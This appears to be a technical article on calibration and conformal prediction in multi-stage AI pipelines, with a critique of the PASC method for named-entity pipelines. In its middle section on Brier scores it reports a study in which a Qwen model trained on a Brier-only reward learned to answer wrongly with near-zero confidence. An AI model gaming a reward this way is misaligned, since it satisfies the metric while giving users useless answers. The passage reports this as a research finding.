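# Limits of uncertainty calibration in multi-stage AI systems

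## Calibration, coverage and systems built from several components

Many AI systems work in steps, with each program passing its result to the next. A statistical procedure then attaches a probability to the final result. Uncertainty calibration is the part of statistics and machine learning that tries to make such probabilities match how often the results are correct. For example, a system that extracts facts from news text might use three programs. The first finds the names in a sentence, the second links each name to a database entry, and the third assigns the entry a type, such as person, company or city. Given the sentence "Charlotte will chair the meeting on Monday," the first program wrongly marks "Charlotte" as a place. The second searches for places with that name and picks the entry for Charlotte, North Carolina. The third assigns the type "city", which is correct for that entry.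 The system returns this result with a confidence of 90%.

Real name finders have made this mistake. *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (2019), a study of gender bias in such programs, found that the leading ones of the time almost always tagged "Charlotte", the eighth most popular name for baby girls in the United States in 2018, as a location, even where the context made it clear that the name belonged to a person. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2021) gives examples of the opposite error, in which a program labels the cities of Gonzales, Louisiana, and Obama, Japan, as people. In both cases the program relies on the name's usual type and neglects the sentence around it. Current models are far better at this, but a program later in the chain still has to work with the output of the earlier ones.

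A pipeline is a system whose components work in sequence, each using the output of earlier ones. A component is upstream of the later components that depend on its output, so the name finder here is upstream of the other two. In *PASC*, Kotte (2026) built and calibrated a pipeline with these same three parts. A small language model tags the names, a second model generates the title of the matching database entry, and a third chooses among 18 types.

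Testing or calibrating these outputs requires a reference answer, which testers treat as right even if the annotator who wrote it made a mistake. For the sentence above, an annotator might enter "person" and the database entry for the Charlotte Reed who sits on the committee. Outputs are calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 90% of the outputs given a 90% probability should be true. Linking one sentence to the wrong Charlotte doesn't refute the 90% figure, since about one in ten of these outputs will be wrong even if the figure is accurate.

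Many methods return a prediction set, which is a set of candidate answers, and attach the probability to the whole set rather than to a single answer. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the reference answer. If the reference answer is Charlotte Reed and the linking program returns both Charlotte Reed and Charlotte, North Carolina, the case counts as a success, even if the city is listed first. It counts as a miss if the program returns only the city.

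### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used method for building prediction sets with guaranteed coverage. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed the general theory from the late 1990s on, and Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates recount in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). The method treats the model as a black box and needs only a way to score candidates.

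The score is called a nonconformity score, and it is high when a candidate answer fits the input badly according to the model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) starts with a simple one, one minus the probability that the model gives to the candidate. If the linking program gives 0.93 to the city and 0.02 to Charlotte Reed, the city scores 0.07 and Reed scores 0.98. The user then picks a tolerable miss rate α, say 0.1, and an engineer proceeds as follows.

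1. Freeze the pipeline and the score. Nobody retrains or adjusts either from here on.
2. Collect n cases with reference answers that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
3. Run the pipeline on each case and compute the score of its reference answer.
4. Sort the n scores from low to high and take the one at position k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
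5. For a new input, return every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 19 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Suppose that score is 0.62. The linking program then returns every entry to which it gives a probability of at least 0.38, which can be two entries, one, or none. For the Charlotte sentence it returns only the city, because 0.93 is above 0.38 and 0.02 is below it. This one-member set looks like a confident answer, but it leaves out the correct entry and is one of the misses that α allows for.

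The coverage guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that calibration and test cases could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy it. So do draws without replacement from a fixed pool, which are not independent, so the assumption is weaker than the usual one in statistics. (Real deployments often violate it all the same, a matter for a later section.)

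Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the reference answer on the new input. Sₙ₊₁ exists, but nobody can compute it when the system runs because the reference answer is unknown. The same frozen function produces all n+1 scores, so if the cases are exchangeable, the scores are too. Assume for now that no two scores are equal, and rank them from lowest to highest. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains in an informal version of the proof that the new case has no special status in the group. Its score is therefore equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n+1.

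One step remains, which is to connect that rank to the threshold. The set contains the reference answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score. If Sₙ₊₁ has rank k or lower among all n+1 scores, at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score lies above it and the set contains the answer. If its rank is k+1 or higher, at least k calibration scores lie below it and the set misses. Coverage is therefore the probability of a rank from 1 to k:

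k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

The example has 20 equally likely ranks. Ranks 1 to 18 give coverage and ranks 19 and 20 give a miss, so the probability of coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%.

Leaving the n+1 out of the formula lowers coverage. With 20 calibration cases, an engineer who simply covers 90% of them takes the 18th smallest score as the threshold and gets a true coverage of 18/21, or 85.7%. The formula gives position ⌈21 × 0.9⌉ = 19 and a coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. With eight cases or fewer, the formula at α = 0.1 gives a position beyond the end of the list. The threshold is then infinite and the method returns every candidate, because no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage with so little data.

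The proof does not depend on how good the pipeline is. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random samples of the possible answers, just large enough to reach the promised coverage. An unreliable name finder has a similar but milder effect. It mis-tags people in the calibration cases as well as in the new ones, so the reference answers in those calibration cases get bad scores. If this happens often enough, the threshold rises and the sets grow.

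The proof assumes that the score was fixed beforehand. If an engineer compares two models' errors on the calibration cases and keeps the better model, the guarantee no longer holds, because the score now depends on the calibration cases but not on the new case. Angelopoulos and colleagues set this as an exercise, and the mistake is easy to make in practice.

Coverage also has an upper limit. Rounding up adds less than one position, so without ties

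1−α ≤ coverage ≤ 1−α + 1/(n+1).

With 19 calibration cases the bounds are 90% and 95%, and with 999 they are 90% and 90.1%. The lower bound still holds when scores tie, but the upper bound is no longer guaranteed. In the worst case, every candidate gets the same score on every input, so the threshold equals that score, every candidate passes, and coverage is 100% whatever α the user chose. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore add to the upper bound the probability that the new score ties with at least one calibration score. Breaking ties at random restores the tighter bound, though Angelopoulos and Bates say that practitioners usually don't do this.

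Ties probably affect coverage in Kotte's pipeline. Kotte states the upper bound on coverage without the condition on ties, and with 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1 the bound is 90.1%. Measured coverage is 96.4% at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.05, and the threshold was identical in all five random resamplings. A large block of equal scores around the threshold would produce this pattern, though differences between the calibration and test sentences may contribute. The excess coverage is harmless to anyone who only wants at least 90%, but the user's choice of α had little effect on the coverage achieved.

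### Conformal risk control

Counting each case as either a hit or a miss is too coarse for many tasks. Suppose the pipeline processes whole articles, and the user cares about the share of names in an article for which the set lacks the reference answer. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to bound the average of a chosen loss instead of the miss rate. The loss can be any number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the result is for a case. In this example it is the share of names missed, so an article with two misses among ten names has a loss of 0.2.

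The loss has to move in one direction as the threshold changes. Write λ for the threshold. Raising λ lets more candidates into the sets, so the share of missed names can fall or stay the same but never rise. The rule, in a form equivalent to the one that Angelopoulos (2026) gives in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, is to choose the smallest λ for which

(n/(n+1)) × (average loss on the calibration cases at λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

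The rule picks the smallest λ that satisfies the inequality, so the sets are no larger than the bound requires. If the threshold works as a filter and stricter filtering lowers the loss, the same rule picks the least restrictive filter that satisfies the inequality.

The term 1/(n+1) accounts for the new case. Its loss is unknown but cannot exceed 1, so the left-hand side is the highest possible average loss over all n+1 cases. The proof uses a hypothetical analyst who also sees the new reference answer and picks the smallest λ that brings the actual average over all n+1 cases to α or below. The rule's threshold also brings that average to α or below, so it is at least as high as the analyst's, and the loss on the new case is at most the loss under the analyst's choice. Because the analyst's choice treats all n+1 cases alike, exchangeability implies that the new case's expected loss under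 that choice equals the expected average, which is at most α.

With 99 calibration articles and α = 0.1, the rule requires an average calibration loss of at most 9.09% instead of 10%. With 19 single-name cases, the same α, and a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, it allows one miss. The smallest threshold that leaves only one score above it is the 18th smallest score. Split conformal prediction uses the same threshold, so it is a special case of the rule.

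Some natural losses can rise as well as fall when the threshold gets stricter. The error rate among the answers a system chooses to give is one example, because a stricter threshold may remove three correct answers and leave a wrong one. For such losses the rule above can fail by any margin. Angelopoulos replaces the one-direction condition with a stability condition, which concerns how much the average loss changes when the engineer leaves one case out of the calibration data. If leaving a case out can raise the average loss by at most β, a procedure that would hold the loss to α−β with the new case included holds it to α without it. For an arbitrary bounded loss, with the threshold restricted to a fixed grid and zero loss at the end of the grid, choosing the first threshold whose average calibration loss is at most α overshoots α by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, much more slowly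 than the 1/(n+1) of the ordinary rule.

### What the average runs over

Both guarantees are averages over the random draw of both the calibration cases and the new input. But an engineer calibrates once and then runs the system on thousands of inputs with the same threshold. The long-run coverage of that threshold may be above or below 90%, depending on which cases were drawn for the calibration set.

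For independent cases without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of this long-run coverage when (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number. It is a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1), whose mean is 1−α and whose variance is α(1−α)/(n+2). For 19 cases and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and roughly one calibration set in twelve gives a long-run coverage below 80%. For 999 cases, the standard deviation is just under one point. The guarantee of 90% coverage on average holds for both sizes, but a user who will rely on a single threshold is better off with 999 cases. An engineer who wants more assurance can use a smaller α, chosen from the same distribution so that, say, 95% of calibration sets give at least 90% coverage.

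Coverage is also an average over inputs, and more data does not change that. Suppose one sentence in ten contains a person whose name is also the name of a city, and the pipeline misses all of these and covers all the rest. Coverage is 90%, as promised, but for a sentence about a person named Charlotte, the chance of a correct set is zero. The 90% describes the whole stream of sentences and does not show how likely the system is to be right about a particular one.

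If the inputs fall into a few known groups, an engineer can nearly guarantee 90% coverage for each input separately by computing a threshold for each group from its own calibration cases. Each group then gets its own guarantee, though it is still an average within the group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no useful guarantee for each input is possible when inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input ever comes up twice. A method that guaranteed coverage 1−α at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, would have to include every conceivable answer with probability at least 1−α. For 90% coverage, it would do no better than a method that ignores the data, returns all possible answers 90% of the time and returns nothing the other 10%.

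A per-input coverage guarantee needs assumptions about the data, for instance that similar inputs have similar answers, and the appeal of conformal methods was that they did without such assumptions. For any input x and any answer y, however absurd, we can change the data distribution slightly so that, with a tiny probability ε, a case is exactly x with y as its reference answer. The guarantee must also hold under the changed distribution, where y is the right answer for x, so the prediction set for x must include y with probability at least 1−α. A calibration set of n cases contains the planted case with probability at most nε, so under the original distribution the probability of including y can be lower by at most nε. Because ε can be as small as we like, the prediction set must include even an absurd answer with probability at least 1−α under the original distribution too.

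The discussion so far takes the success event as given. In the textbook version, the event is that the set contains the reference answer, which enters the calculation through the scores. Kotte's experiments show how easily the reference answer can drop out. The general definition scores the reference answer for each component, but the implementation uses one minus the probability of the component's own top choice, which is the predicted tag, the top-ranked database entry or the best-fitting type. The success event is then that all three scores fall below a common threshold. Suppose a sentence mentions a committee member named Charlotte, and the name finder gives 99% to "location". Its score is 0.01, and the linking program and the type classifier may also have low scores because Charlotte is a well-known city. The theorem still holds for these scores, so at least 90% of new sentences will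 fall below the threshold if they are exchangeable with the calibration sentences. But whether the pipeline mistook a person for a city does not affect the calculation. Anyone reading such a figure therefore has to check which event it refers to and whether that event means the answer is right.

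## Why an honest probability does not make an answer more accurate

Even a calibrated probability that an answer is right only measures how often the system is wrong, without correcting its errors. Suppose Ada and Ben judge whether "Charlotte" means a person in a stream of news sentences, and that it does in 60% of them. Ada says 60% every time without reading the sentences. Ben reads them. He says 90% for 62.5% of the sentences, and "Charlotte" means a person in 90% of those. He says 10% for the rest, and it means a person in 10% of those. Both are calibrated, but if they have to answer yes or no, Ada always says yes and is wrong 40% of the time, while Ben is wrong 10% of the time.

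### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures this difference. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Ada's score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Ben's is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 in both of his groups of sentences.

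In 1973 Allan Murphy split the score into three parts. Group the cases by stated probability. Let p_k be the probability stated in group k, q_k the share of that group in which the event happens, w_k the group's share of all cases, and ȳ the overall frequency of the event. Then

Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k (q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. A high reliability value means poor calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that the average squared error within a group is q_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − q_k)p_k², which equals (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k). A forecaster can remove the first term by stating the true frequency, q_k. The second term remains even when the forecaster is honest, and it is small only in groups where the event almost always or almost never happens. Its average over the groups equals uncertainty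 minus resolution.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada, always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ben, 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Ben, rounding to 100% or 0% | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

If Ben rounds his probabilities, he is overconfident but still scores far better than Ada. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the reliability term is exactly what a forecaster gains by replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency for that group. Ben would gain 0.01 and Ada nothing. Zhu and Ebert write in their guide to checking weather forecasts that, as a general rule, statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but can't improve resolution.

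The rule holds beyond the Brier score. Refinement error is the part of a forecaster's loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) explains that it depends on how much of the variation in outcomes the predictions capture, whether or not they are overconfident. No transformation of a finished model's outputs can lower it, according to *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides refinement error into loss from information that the score discards and loss from uncertainty that the input leaves open. Ada's problem is discarded information, and she would have to read the sentences to fix it. Ben's remaining errors may come from sentences like "Charlotte is expecting visitors", which he would need the rest of the article to interpret.

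Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model that rates its own answers can influence the uncertainty term, ȳ(1 − ȳ), because it also chooses the answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports an extreme case, from training the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to answer questions and state its confidence with a reward based on the Brier score alone. On test questions of medium difficulty, the trained model gave wrong answers with a confidence near zero. Its accuracy was 0.0000, its Brier score was 0.0001, and its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, was 0.005. When the reward also counted correct answers, the same model reached 63% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.042. The version trained on the Brier score alone therefore ranks better on both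 calibration error and Brier score, even though its answers to the test questions were wrong.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly states p. If the Brier score is the only reward, the expected reward is −p(1 − p). This is as high for an answer that is certain to be wrong as for one that is certain to be right, and wrong answers are easier to produce. If a correct answer also earns one point, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models with a combined reward of this kind and, consistent with the algebra, finds that the calibration term does not reduce accuracy.

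### What recalibration changes

Engineers more often leave the model alone and adjust its probabilities afterwards. The most popular way to do this is temperature scaling, which Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, analyse in detail. It raises every class probability to the power 1/T and divides by the sum, so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

new p_k = p_k^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

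A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. To choose T, an engineer finds the value that minimises the average of −log(probability of the reference answer) over a set of labelled calibration cases. If the model makes at least one mistake on this set, a single best value exists and is easy to find. If it makes none, which is a danger with small sets, minimising the average drives T towards zero and the model's confidence towards 100%.

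Suppose that a classifier that chooses among three types gives "city" a 95% probability for "Charlotte", again in the sentence "Charlotte will chair the meeting on Monday". The classifier was badly overconfident on the calibration cases, and the best temperature is 3.45.

| Type | Original probability | Raised to the power 1/3.45 | After division by the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.985 | 0.60 |
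| Person (right) | 0.04 | 0.393 | 0.24 |
| Company | 0.01 | 0.263 | 0.16 |

The confidence in "city" falls from 0.95 to 0.60, which may be exactly how often the classifier is right in such cases, but the output is still "city". Raising numbers to a positive power never changes their order, so no temperature can put "person" first. Neither can any other recalibration that preserves the order of the scores.

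Some calibration methods can change a model's answers. Matrix scaling multiplies the model's raw scores by a fitted matrix and can move another class to the top, which may raise or lower accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method in this linear family that never changes the predicted class. Gruber and Buettner note in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* that most modern methods deliberately avoid such changes because users don't want to lose accuracy. They also prove that the expected calibration error can be zero while the full set of probabilities is far from calibrated, since this measure covers only the top answer. A doctor might care a great deal about a 4% probability of an aggressive cancer, even when it is the model's second-ranked diagnosis.

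Recalibration also does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied temperature scaling to a language model's stated confidence on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The best temperature was about 47.9, which compressed stated confidences from a range of 50% to 100% into a range of 50% to 62%. The answers kept the same order by confidence, so someone who acts only on the most confident 30% would act on the same answers as before and make the same mistakes.

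With three or more classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how inputs rank by top probability. For example, an input with probabilities 0.79, 0.105 and 0.105 has a higher top probability than one with 0.69, 0.31 and 0, but a temperature of 2 changes these top values to 0.58 and 0.60. Temperature scaling uses all the probabilities, which can hold information that the top value alone lacks.

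Generated text is a bigger exception. Suppose a language model is asked which state Charlotte is in, and it gives "Virginia" a probability of 0.4 and "North Carolina", "NC" and "N.C." 0.2 each. Together, the three spellings of the right answer lead by 0.6 to 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The squares are 0.16 for "Virginia" and a total of 0.12 for the other three, so "Virginia" now leads with 57%. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, fitted a single temperature to the model's word-by-word probabilities. This improved both the calibration of the model's confidence in meanings and how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The result doesn't contradict the rule about finished outputs, because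 the temperature here acts on the distribution that produces the answers.

### What honest probabilities are good for

An honest probability helps people decide what to do with an answer. Suppose that acting on a wrong judgement about "Charlotte" costs $10, and that a manual check costs $2 and catches every error. Checking saves money when the probability of an error is above 20%. Ada honestly says she is 60% sure, so her employer would expect to lose $4 per sentence without checking, and pays $2 to check each one instead. If she claimed to be 95% sure, the employer would expect to lose only 50 cents, skip the checks and lose $4 on average. Ben is 90% sure of each of his answers, so the employer acts on them unchecked and loses $1 on average. Ada's honesty cuts the employer's cost from $4 to $2, but she would have to read the sentences to do as well as Ben.

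*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) is about the same two benefits. If a calibrated image classifier gives 60% confidence for half of its inputs and 40% for the other half, we can calculate without labels that its accuracy is 50%. A bank with calibrated default probabilities can use the loan terms alone to set its lending threshold at the default probability where expected profit is zero.

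According to the blogpost, decisions about single cases depend on discrimination. Its example holds the classifier's accuracy at 50% and varies only the confidence estimates. An estimate of 50% for every image is calibrated but gives no reason to trust one label over another. With calibrated estimates of 60% for half the images and 40% for the rest, a user who keeps only the more confident half gets 60% accuracy. With calibrated estimates of 80% and 20%, the user gets 80%.

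Suppose the estimates for those last two halves are 90% and 70%, although the true rates are still 80% and 20%. These estimates are miscalibrated, but they rank the images just as well. A user with labelled validation cases can find the right threshold and again get 80% accuracy. A user without labels who wants 80% accuracy would accept every image, because the estimates average 80%, and would get 50%. Calibration can therefore replace labels once the system is in use, although calibrating the system requires labels.

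Some theoretical work claims that a decision-maker can do no better than to treat a calibrated prediction as the true probability. Computer scientist Jessica Hullman points out that this assumes the decision-maker knows nothing except the prediction. A doctor who has talked to the patient has information the model lacks, so the best decision may differ from the one based on the prediction alone. This situation is common because organisations often keep a human expert involved for this extra information, without which they could automate the decision.

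Hullman also notes that calibration doesn't determine the prediction for any individual. Ada and Ben are both calibrated, but for the same sentence she says 60% while he may say 10%. Some algorithms achieve calibration on a sequence of cases by adding noise to their predictions. A doctor who has to defend one decision in court needs to show that no better decision was possible with the information available, and a calibration record can't prove that.

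### Deciding when to stop

Systems with several stages often use confidence to decide whether to go on. Early-exit neural networks do this within one model, using small classifiers at intermediate layers. The computation stops as soon as one of them is confident enough, which saves time on easy inputs. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) argue that better calibration of these classifiers isn't enough to improve stopping decisions, although many engineers assumed it was.

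When no layer can classify an image correctly, accurate confidence scores are low at every exit, so the network runs to the end and is still wrong. The decision to continue should depend on whether more computation would help, which these scores don't measure. Kubaty and colleagues also prove that if every exit gave the true class probabilities for each input, all exits would be identical and the later ones would be unnecessary. In a useful network, then, the exits are calibrated at best on average over groups of inputs. Going deeper reliably helps only if the later exits sort inputs into finer groups than the earlier ones, and calibrating each exit separately doesn't ensure this.

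An alternative is to predict whether stopping is the right choice. It is if the current answer is correct, or if every later exit would also be wrong. A small added network estimates the probability that stopping is right from the five highest class probabilities at the current exit and the probabilities of the same classes at earlier exits.

Kubaty and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. An MSDNet model was 71.4% accurate on CIFAR-100 images with a quarter of the full computing budget. Temperature scaling cut its average calibration error from 0.21 to 0.02 and raised accuracy to 71.9%. The stopping predictor reached 73.3%, with a calibration error of 0.15. On the larger ImageNet collection, calibration lowered a ViT-Small model's accuracy from 39.7% to 39.4% at a quarter of the budget and raised it by a point at half the budget. Kubaty and colleagues also deliberately made the calibrated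 MSDNet model overconfident by multiplying its temperatures by 0.3, which improved its balance of accuracy and computation.

These differences are small, and they almost disappear with three quarters of the budget. Calibration helped in most of the comparisons, but calibration error was a poor predictor of which network would stop at the right time. The best-performing method estimated the probability of the event on which the decision depends.

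### Are model failures a form of miscalibration?

In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define miscalibration much more broadly, as a systematic mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. They argue that many failures researchers study separately are forms of it, from invented facts to GPT-4o answering "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. If they are right, better calibration would seem to mean better answers.

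Whether an honest probability makes an answer more accurate depends on which quantities calibration requires to match. For each of four kinds of miscalibration, the last column of the table shows whether correcting it adjusts a number or changes an answer.

| Kind | What should match | Its target | Does the fix change the output? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilistic | Sampled outcomes | A distribution specified in the prompt | Yes |
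| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | How often such claims are correct | No, if it only rescales the confidence |
| Distributional | The spread of valid outputs | A reference distribution | Yes |
| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its competence or of an action's value | Actual success or usefulness | It can, by changing when the model searches, asks or declines |

A more honest confidence figure can't fix a model that outputs "7" too often, because it doesn't change how often the model outputs "7". For this kind of failure, calibration means changing the answer distribution itself, and Hu and colleagues mostly call for such changes. They describe raising the temperature to get more varied text as a patch and ask developers to preserve or restore calibration during training, partly because models are often well calibrated after their initial training on text and lose this in the later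 stages that make them helpful. For the semantic kind, their formal definition of a calibration method agrees with the earlier part of this section. The method turns a score s(x, a) for answer a to input x into a new score h(s(x, a)) without changing the answer. They also write that a calibrated model can still be wrong, and that their framework is for diagnosis and doesn't claim that miscalibration is the only root cause of these failures.

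So the disagreement is largely about how broadly to use the word. Their broader use has some merit, because a language model's answers and its confidence can come from the same distribution, and retraining can improve both. But a closer match to the training data doesn't guarantee better answers. If a third of web pages gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that matched them perfectly would output Sydney a third of the time. The Qwen experiment showed that training for honest confidence can even destroy accuracy if the reward leaves out correctness.

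Models may also be limited in how well they can tell their own errors from what they know. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call this a discrimination gap and argue that it is an obstacle to eliminating invented facts. They propose that models at least express their uncertainty faithfully, which they describe as a form of honesty. A user could then check a doubtful answer or look for another source.

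Semantic calibration, as Hu and colleagues define it, also needs a function that returns 1 if an answer is correct for an input and 0 otherwise. A program can compute this for a question with one short answer. When a pipeline returns a name, a database entry and a type, an engineer has to decide which of the three must be right, and how closely each must match its reference answer, before anyone can calibrate a probability of success.

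## What the acceptance event of a pipeline contains

An acceptance event is the precisely defined outcome that counts as success, and the calibrated probability is the probability of that outcome. The strictest choice here is to require that the name tag, the database entry and the type all pass.

Calibrating each component for 90% coverage doesn't guarantee that all three will succeed on 90% of sentences. Each component misses 10% of sentences, so joint coverage, the share of sentences on which all three succeed, can range from 70% if no two misses fall on the same sentence to 90% if all the misses fall on the same sentences. If the misses are independent, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%. In a pipeline the misses tend to coincide, because a linking program that receives a person tagged as a place will usually pick the wrong entry too.

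The Bonferroni correction guarantees joint coverage whatever the pattern of misses. To keep the joint miss rate at or below α, an engineer calibrates each of the K components to miss at most α/K of the time. The probability that at least one component misses can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most K × α/K = α. With three components and α = 0.1, each needs 96.7% coverage. Joint coverage is then 90% if the misses never coincide, 90.3% if they are independent, and 96.7% if they always coincide. The correction therefore barely exceeds the 90% target when components are independent, but can exceed it by up to 6.7 points when they fail together. It also needs more data, because a finite threshold requires at least 29 calibration cases at 96.7% coverage, compared with nine at 90%.

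### One threshold for the highest score

Kotte's method, PASC (short for Pipeline-Aware Split Conformal), replaces the sum with a maximum. If s₁, …, s_K are the scores of the K components on one input and q is a common threshold, then

s₁ ≤ q, s₂ ≤ q, …, s_K ≤ q all hold exactly when max(s₁, …, s_K) ≤ q.

Calibrating a whole pipeline is then the same as calibrating a single score. An engineer keeps only the highest of the K scores for each of the n calibration cases, then sets q from these maxima as in ordinary split conformal prediction. For a new input, each component returns the candidates that score at or below q, and the system accepts the output if the highest of its K scores is at or below q.

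The theorem states that if the cases are exchangeable, all K scores on a new case are at or below q with probability at least 1−α. The same function computes each case's maximum score, so the maxima are also exchangeable, and the ranking argument for a single score applies to them. The proof needs no assumption about how the misses are related, because the calibration cases already reflect how often they coincide.

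Kotte also shows that the maximum is the only summary of the scores that reproduces the joint event at every common threshold. This result doesn't specify how to scale the scores before taking the maximum, and the scale matters. In Kotte's pipeline, the type classifier's scores cluster near 0.01 for common types and near 0.77 for rare ones. Their average is 0.311, so roughly 40% are in the upper cluster. A threshold that keeps 90% of the maxima must therefore lie in or above that cluster. At such a threshold, the name finder passes even when it gives its tags a probability of only about 23%.

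Kotte calibrated on 1,000 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of English news text with hand-labelled names, and tested on 500 more. Kotte also tested the same thresholds on 500 tweets from WNUT-17 and 500 Wikipedia sentences from WikiNEuRal. The target was 90% in every test.

| Test sentences | Each component calibrated alone | Bonferroni | PASC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoNLL-2003 news | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
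| Twitter | 64.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Wikipedia | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| The fifth of the news sentences with the least confident name tags | 30.0% | 67.0% | 82.0% |

In a fourth experiment, Kotte lengthened the pipeline to six components, using synthetic scores derived from the real ones. Joint coverage with separate calibration fell to about 53%, as expected under independence (0.9⁶ = 0.531), while PASC stayed near the target. A real pipeline can lose much less coverage. The news result was 86.5%, compared with the 72.9% expected under independence.

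PASC's advantage in coverage comes entirely from the hardest fifth of the sentences. Those 100 sentences account for all 18 of PASC's misses and all 33 of Bonferroni's, and all three methods covered every sentence in the other four fifths. Kotte sorted the sentences by the name finder's confidence, so the pipeline apparently never missed when the name finder was fairly sure. If a miss meant a wrong answer, the name finder would never have made a confident mistake, which would be remarkable.

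### Confidence in place of correctness

A simpler explanation is that a miss here means low confidence, because Kotte describes experimental scores that use each component's own top choice, while the theory uses the reference answer. This difference determines what happens to the sentence "Charlotte will chair the meeting on Monday".

| Component | Top choice and its probability | Score as described | Reference answer and its probability | Score in the theory |
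| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name finder | Location, 0.99 | 0.01 | Person, 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Linking program | Charlotte, North Carolina, 0.93 | 0.07 | Charlotte Reed, 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Type classifier | City, 0.95 | 0.05 | Person, 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Maximum | | 0.07 | | 0.995 |

At a threshold of 0.77, the described scores pass easily and the theoretical ones fail. The later components are confident because they build on a plausible first mistake, so three confident components provide little more evidence than the name finder alone.

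Overlooked names can be even easier to accept. Kotte assigns a linking score of zero to a sentence without entities and calls it trivially covered. If the name finder misses the only name in a sentence, the linking program has nothing to link, so the linking score is also zero. The main text computes the name finder's score over every word, but the appendix uses only the words inside entities. Under the appendix's definition, a name finder that never tags anything would have excellent coverage because it has no uncertain tags to count.

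For these scores, the theorem still limits the share of sentences above the threshold to 10% on average, so a company that sends those sentences to human reviewers can plan its staffing. It doesn't guarantee how often the accepted outputs are right, which depends on how closely confidence corresponds to correctness. Kotte writes in an appendix that "PASC does not make an incorrect pipeline correct", and that when the name finder fails badly, calibration can recover semantic correctness (whether an output means what the right answer means) only if someone changes the model or loosens the acceptance rule. Elsewhere, Kotte presents the method as a way to tell whether a user can trust the full output at risk level α, but with the scores as described, it shows only whether the pipeline will be confident.

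The set sizes also suggest that the higher coverage doesn't come from better answers. All three methods return 1.083 candidates on average, and Kotte concludes from this that PASC gains coverage without looser prediction sets. But the type classifier alone also averages 1.083. Raising a threshold can only add candidates, so two thresholds that give the same average size on the same sentences give the same sets, which contain the same reference answers. The ten-point gain over separate calibration must therefore come from the name finder or the linking program, where a looser threshold lets less confident outputs pass.

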